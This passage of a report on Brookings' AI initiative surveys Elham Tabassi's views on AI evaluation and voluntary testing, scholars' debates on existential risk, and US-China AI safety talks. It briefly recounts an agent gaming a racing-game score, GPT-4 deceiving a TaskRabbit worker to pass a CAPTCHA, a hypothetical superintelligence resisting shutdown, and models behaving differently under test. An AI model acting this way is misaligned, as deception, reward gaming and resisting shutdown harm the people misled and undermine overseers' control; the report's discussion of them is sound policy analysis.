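The slogan also claims too much. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, a page about the joint project with the two universities, says that any system of accountability or liability depends on a reliable and scalable way to understand what AI systems can do. But a court can hold a hospital liable for a death without a benchmark score for its software, and a legislature can ban a use of AI outright. Measurement matters most for rules that depend on how capable or dangerous a particular model is, including most proposals for governing frontier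 models.

The project's practical aims are more modest than the slogan. The three institutions planned more workshops for 2026. They want to produce shared benchmarks, open-source testing tools and detailed logs of what agents do, so that outsiders can audit the agents.

### Her view of standards and voluntary testing

Tabassi spoke more freely in June 2026 on a Brookings podcast about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, with Wirtschafter and Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation. In the transcript, Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), Tabassi called AI a governance problem "very much entangled with technology". She wanted engineers to make systems "trustworthy by design", as they already try to do for security and privacy, and governments and companies to set rules and good practices around them. She did not expect this to remove all risk,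 because she thinks no technology is risk-free.

Wirtschafter asked her about the limits of technical standards, and Tabassi answered that people had not yet done enough with them to know. This is a fair point about standards for AI agents, which hardly exist, but it is less convincing about standards in general. Her own framework was voluntary, so it already depended on the goodwill of its adopters.

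The White House had released Trump's order on frontier models shortly before the recording. Tabassi said that because the testing was voluntary, she didn't think it had "any teeth" to stop a company from releasing a model. Turner Lee warned that if the government alone oversaw these tools, it could use them for more surveillance.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that Tabassi wrote with four colleagues for a meeting of experts that July, explains that under the order developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order does not directly mention testing, and it rules out any mandatory license. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, with NIST "relegated to a consultative role". This was odd because a center at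 NIST already had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two schemes would connect.

Participants at the July meeting generally agreed that the world needed more independent evaluators, beyond government AI safety institutes. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is unclear which views in the summary were Tabassi's. The article discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations, but states that no donation influenced the findings.

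Tabassi did not say on the podcast whether she wanted testing to become compulsory. Her criticism of the order suggests she did, but most of her career suggests she prefers voluntary standards that governments and companies work out together. She may have in mind something like a voluntary standard that a law later requires, which would be consistent with both.

Her latest article, *How are countries evaluating AI models?*, is on the same theme, and she wrote it with the same four colleagues. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* lists it under October 16, 2026.

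### Catastrophic and existential risk

In September 2026, Tabassi discussed existential risk on another Brookings podcast with her colleague Kyle Chan and the host, Thomas Wright. According to the summary of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), they considered how real the danger of runaway AI is, whether existential fears overshadow more immediate threats, and whether governments should regulate.

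In a Brookings article, Tabassi and colleagues warn that people may lose meaningful control of agents that act faster than anyone can review. They want evaluators to study alarms, interfaces and other tools that would let a person step in. They also list dangers that tests before release could miss, such as small errors that build up over a long task and unexpected behavior when many agents interact. People who worry about runaway AI also want to solve these problems, but the article presents them as questions of reliability and oversight and does not mention human extinction.

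On the June podcast, Tabassi worried about who controls AI and whom it serves. She took the Pope's image of the Tower of Babel as a warning about a technology that a few people own and direct from the top, with diversity "engineered out". She also complained that talk of "winning the race" dominated the American debate, and hoped the encyclical would make people ask what AI would do for them. Meserole's early work at Brookings was largely about rivalry with China, so this is a change of emphasis in the initiative's leadership.

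### The initiative's present agenda

The initiative now has five themes, according to Brookings: transparency and accountability in AI governance, AI's effects on jobs and the economy, its use in human development, cooperation between countries, and monitoring of other emerging technologies. National security, which had its own workstream under Meserole in the early plan, is no longer a separate theme, and existential risk is not one either.

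The initiative connects seven centers that do much of the research:

- the Center for Technology Innovation;
- the Center for Universal Education;
- the Center for Sustainable Development;
- the Africa Growth Initiative;
- the Center for Regulation and Markets;
- the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology;
- the John L. Thornton China Center.

Two newer projects go beyond coordinating research. The "TechPolicy bridge" brings together people from technology companies, government, civil society and universities who might not otherwise meet. The "AI capability hub" is meant to give Brookings scholars AI tools, data and help from technical analysts, on the theory that people who use AI in their own work will give better advice about it. Brookings describes the hub mostly in the future tense, so it is unclear how much of it exists.

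The initiative's recent output is broader than Tabassi's interests. Brookings' *AI Governance and its Impact on Democracy* lists her work alongside Wirtschafter's April 2026 study of how federal agencies are adopting AI and Tom Wheeler's July article on the backlash against data centers.

Tabassi still appears to be the director as of December 2026. Brookings gave her that title in June, she was publishing there in mid-October, and there has been no sign of a successor.

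## What other Brookings scholars say about existential risk and US-China rivalry, 2023 to 2026

Few of the Brookings scholars who have discussed existential risk or the AI rivalry with China belong to the AIET Initiative. Most of them work in one of the centers it links, and all write and speak in their own names.

| Scholar | Post at Brookings | Relation to the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Elham Tabassi | Director of the initiative | Member |
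| Valerie Wirtschafter | Fellow, Foreign Policy | Member |
| Darrell West | Senior fellow, Center for Technology Innovation | Linked center |
| Nicol Turner Lee | Director, Center for Technology Innovation | Linked center |
| Tom Wheeler | Visiting fellow, Center for Technology Innovation | Linked center |
| Cameron Kerry | Distinguished visiting fellow, Center for Technology Innovation | Linked center |
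| Kyle Chan | Fellow, John L. Thornton China Center | Linked center |
| Ryan Hass | Director, John L. Thornton China Center | Linked center |
| Anton Korinek | Nonresident fellow, Economic Studies (in 2023) | None known |
| Bill Galston | Senior fellow, Governance Studies | None known |

West was John R. Allen's main partner in the initiative's early work, but Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026) lists only the Center for Technology Innovation as his affiliation.

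### The 2023 webinar on frontier models

On September 14, 2023, six weeks before Chris Meserole's new job became public, Brookings held a webinar on regulating frontier models. According to the transcript (Brookings, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023), Sanjay Patnaik, director of the Center on Regulation and Markets, introduced it, and the economist Korinek moderated. The speakers were Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and a panel that included Dan Hendrycks, Gillian Hadfield and Adam Thierer.

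The panelists already disagreed on that year's main question, whether governments should check the most powerful models before release. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, had proposed that governments keep a register of the largest models, so that officials would at least know which models existed and who was building them. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed licensing AI developers and wanted existing agencies and courts to deal with harms as they appeared.

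Much of this disagreement is about which mistakes people can repair. Thierer's approach suits a biased loan decision, because a court can compensate the applicant afterwards. No court can compensate anyone for extinction, so if it is at all likely, someone has to check the models before release. Even then, licensing may protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain, because startups often can't afford the lawyers. Hadfield's register is cheap and useful whatever one believes about extinction, though it wouldn't stop a dangerous release.

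Korinek's recent warnings are mostly economic. In July 2026 he and three other economists organized an open letter asking policymakers for "guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. More than 200 people signed it, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). By October he headed Transformative AI Economic Studies at the Anthropic Institute. He told an audience in Washington that policymakers should prepare for a range of outcomes and that, if growth is fast, the hard problem will be distributing the gains.

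### The 2025 case for dealing with urgent harms first

The most complete argument about existential risk from a Brookings scholar is *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 11, 2025). Its author is most likely Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation. According to Baker (2023) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, MacCarthy had called the existential risks of AI a fantasy two years earlier. The 2025 article is milder. It accepts that the danger could become real but argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time and energy on more urgent harms.

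The first half explains why AI companies were "not very close" to building a system that could threaten people. Many in the industry expected AI as capable as humans by 2030, because models had improved rapidly as companies trained them with more data and computing power. The author replied that exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite system and already seemed to be slowing. OpenAI had released what was meant to be GPT-5 as GPT-4.5, a modest improvement that made up answers about 37 percent of the time. Newer "reasoning" models, which use more computing power while answering, had improved mainly in science, math, logic and coding, where a computer can check the answers during training.

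The author also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Critics of those methods disagreed about what was missing. Gary Marcus wanted a return to symbolic reasoning, Yann LeCun wanted systems that learn from the physical world, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that general intelligence requires the capacity to feel.

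The second half explains why such a system would be dangerous if someone built it. The author saw AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, and therefore thought the danger came from giving them badly specified tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, and it went in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. In another, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Although nobody had told it to lie, it got help from a worker on the site TaskRabbit by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight.

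With narrow systems like these, the damage stays limited. A generally intelligent system might be able to improve itself until it far surpassed people, and then a badly specified task could be catastrophic. The author used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system told to make paper clips. The system takes resources from everything else, realizes that people will try to switch it off, and fights them to finish the job. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, considers survival the most dangerous goal such a system could adopt while pursuing its task. The author concluded that building general intelligence would be extremely risky until researchers had made progress on this problem, but that they had "plenty of time".

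The two halves are consistent, since a person can believe that a danger is both grave and distant enough to deal with later. But the advice then depends almost entirely on the timing, which is the weakest part of the article.

The survey asked about methods, not dates, so a researcher who doubted that scaling would be enough could still have expected a breakthrough soon. The exception for math and coding also mattered more than the author allowed, because AI research needs those skills most. The article says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That is no longer true, given the rapid progress that METR reported in November 2026. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have introduced a bill that would direct NIST to monitor how companies use advanced AI to do AI research (Euronews, 2026).

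A bigger problem is that the author named no sign that should make policymakers change their priorities. According to the article, a generally intelligent system could soon become superintelligent by improving itself. If so, the danger could soon follow the first clear warning, and governments would need to have their measures ready before that warning.

The article's suggestion about research is more convincing. It supports continued work on the misalignment of today's models, meaning cases where a model does something its developers didn't want, and says this work should help with more capable systems later. A method for catching a model that lies to a TaskRabbit worker might also help catch one that lies to its developers. Policymakers can therefore fund this research without having to choose between addressing current problems and preparing for future ones.

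### The debate of September 2026

By September 2026, people inside the AI companies were warning about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as TheWrap reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging leading AI companies to slow down. Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

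That month Brookings published *Is the AI existential threat real*, a collection in which scholars from across the institution discussed the risks and the regulation needed to prevent them. West also hosted an episode of Brookings' TechTank podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Wheeler and Galston. The warnings probably prompted both, since they followed so closely. The episode shows that human extinction, which West's 2018 report with Allen left out, had become a normal question for policy scholars in Washington, though it is little indication of how likely West thinks extinction is.

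Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a regulatory structure, Common Dreams reported. A pause would be very expensive, so the case for it depends on believing that the danger is serious and near. The Whitesides-Harrigan bill would require much less, and someone who considers the danger unlikely could still support it as a way to find out whether they are right.

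Wheeler's position depends even less on the odds of extinction. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, he is mainly concerned with who makes the decisions. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which he published in September, considers efforts to regulate frontier AI and the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest. In October the Trump administration announced a "morally binding" accord with AI companies, presumably the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord left the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

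Suppose a company promises to test every dangerous model before release. If the company also decides which models count as dangerous, which tests to run and what result would stop a release, it can keep the promise without ever delaying a product. Journalists and customers can hold a company to a public promise, but Wheeler is right that the company decides how strict that promise is.

His objection applies to ordinary harms as much as to catastrophic ones, so people who disagree about existential risk can accept it more easily. But a public regulator would still have to decide how much risk is too much, a question NIST's framework leaves open.

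Turner Lee also wants Congress to do more, but for different reasons. At a Brookings panel in December 2025, where Wheeler also spoke, she warned of "another digital divide, an AI chasm" unless policymakers updated the rules on access, safety and participation. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported that the scholars there worried a few companies were gaining control of computing power, data and large models.

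### Slowing down and the rivalry with China

The usual objection to a slowdown is that if only American companies slow down, Chinese ones may overtake them, and the world would face the same dangers from different developers. Brookings made this objection the title question of the September podcast on which Tabassi and Chan discussed runaway AI.

The gap between Chinese and American models is small enough for the objection to matter. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores can exaggerate a model's abilities, as Tabassi has argued, so the real gap may be wider. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics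 pointed out that Chinese developers don't have to match American ones everywhere to influence the world market.

"Race" may also be a poor description of the US-China rivalry in AI. In June 2026 Hass, Chan and R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, discussed the word on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*. They considered why the two countries had chosen different AI strategies. If the countries have different goals, it is harder to say what losing would mean, and a slowdown in frontier AI development might hurt the United States less than people fear. A slowdown would still matter in hacking and weapons, where a lead of a few months could help either military.

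### The track-two dialogue

Both governments could slow down more safely if each trusted the other to do the same, or at least knew what the other was doing. Experts from the two countries have worked on this in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. Hass and Edelman discussed the dialogue on the sidelines of a United Nations conference in Geneva, for Brookings' *From Geneva*. They drew on seven years of experience with it, so it began in about 2019. Meserole probably helped to organize it while he was at Brookings.

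The two men argued for continuing such talks even while the countries compete. They also discussed concerns both sides share, particularly AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These subjects are promising because neither government gains when a criminal group acquires such a weapon. An agreement on military AI is harder because each side would have to give up something it might want to use against the other.

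Participants in track-two talks can test ideas and learn what the other side means by its terms, but only officials can turn the results into policy. Hass and Edelman discussed the prospects for renewed talks between the governments, and about three months later the governments agreed to hold them. It would be too generous to credit the experts for this, since American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

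### The official dialogue and the incident channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

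In August, before the agreement, Tanner and colleagues, including Kerry and Tabassi, had described a widening divide between the two countries at the international summits on AI governance.

Brookings held an online event on October 6 about how China and the US were moving toward regulating AI models for safety (Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026)). The fullest account comes from China Daily, a state-run newspaper with an interest in promoting dialogue. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including information already public, and work out detailed disclosure rules later. He also thought official talks mattered because Chinese institutions need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

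Although both sides already have public information, sharing it would let officials learn whom to call and how the other side interprets an incident before they have to handle a secret one. The danger is that the two sides never go beyond sharing public information.

Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He wanted technical exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, how to build sealed environments that can contain one, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. These exchanges wouldn't require either country to limit its own AI. Each country would benefit from better tests even if the other cheated, so this may be the most realistic of the three proposals. It also addresses loss of control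 directly, which Meserole's 2018 essay on US-China rivalry did not.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. When asked whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He preferred to start with standards, principles and guidelines.

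Sheehan hoped the November round would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and create a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

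Brookings scheduled another online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, for November 23 to cover how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. It is unclear whether the official November round took place.

An AI incident would be harder to report than a missile launch, although some press coverage compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. A company's employees would probably know about the incident first, and the company would have to tell its own government before that government could warn the other. A warning would also reveal a weakness in one of the country's best models to its main rival. Unless the two sides agree in advance which incidents they must report, each will have a reason to decide that its own are not serious enough to report.
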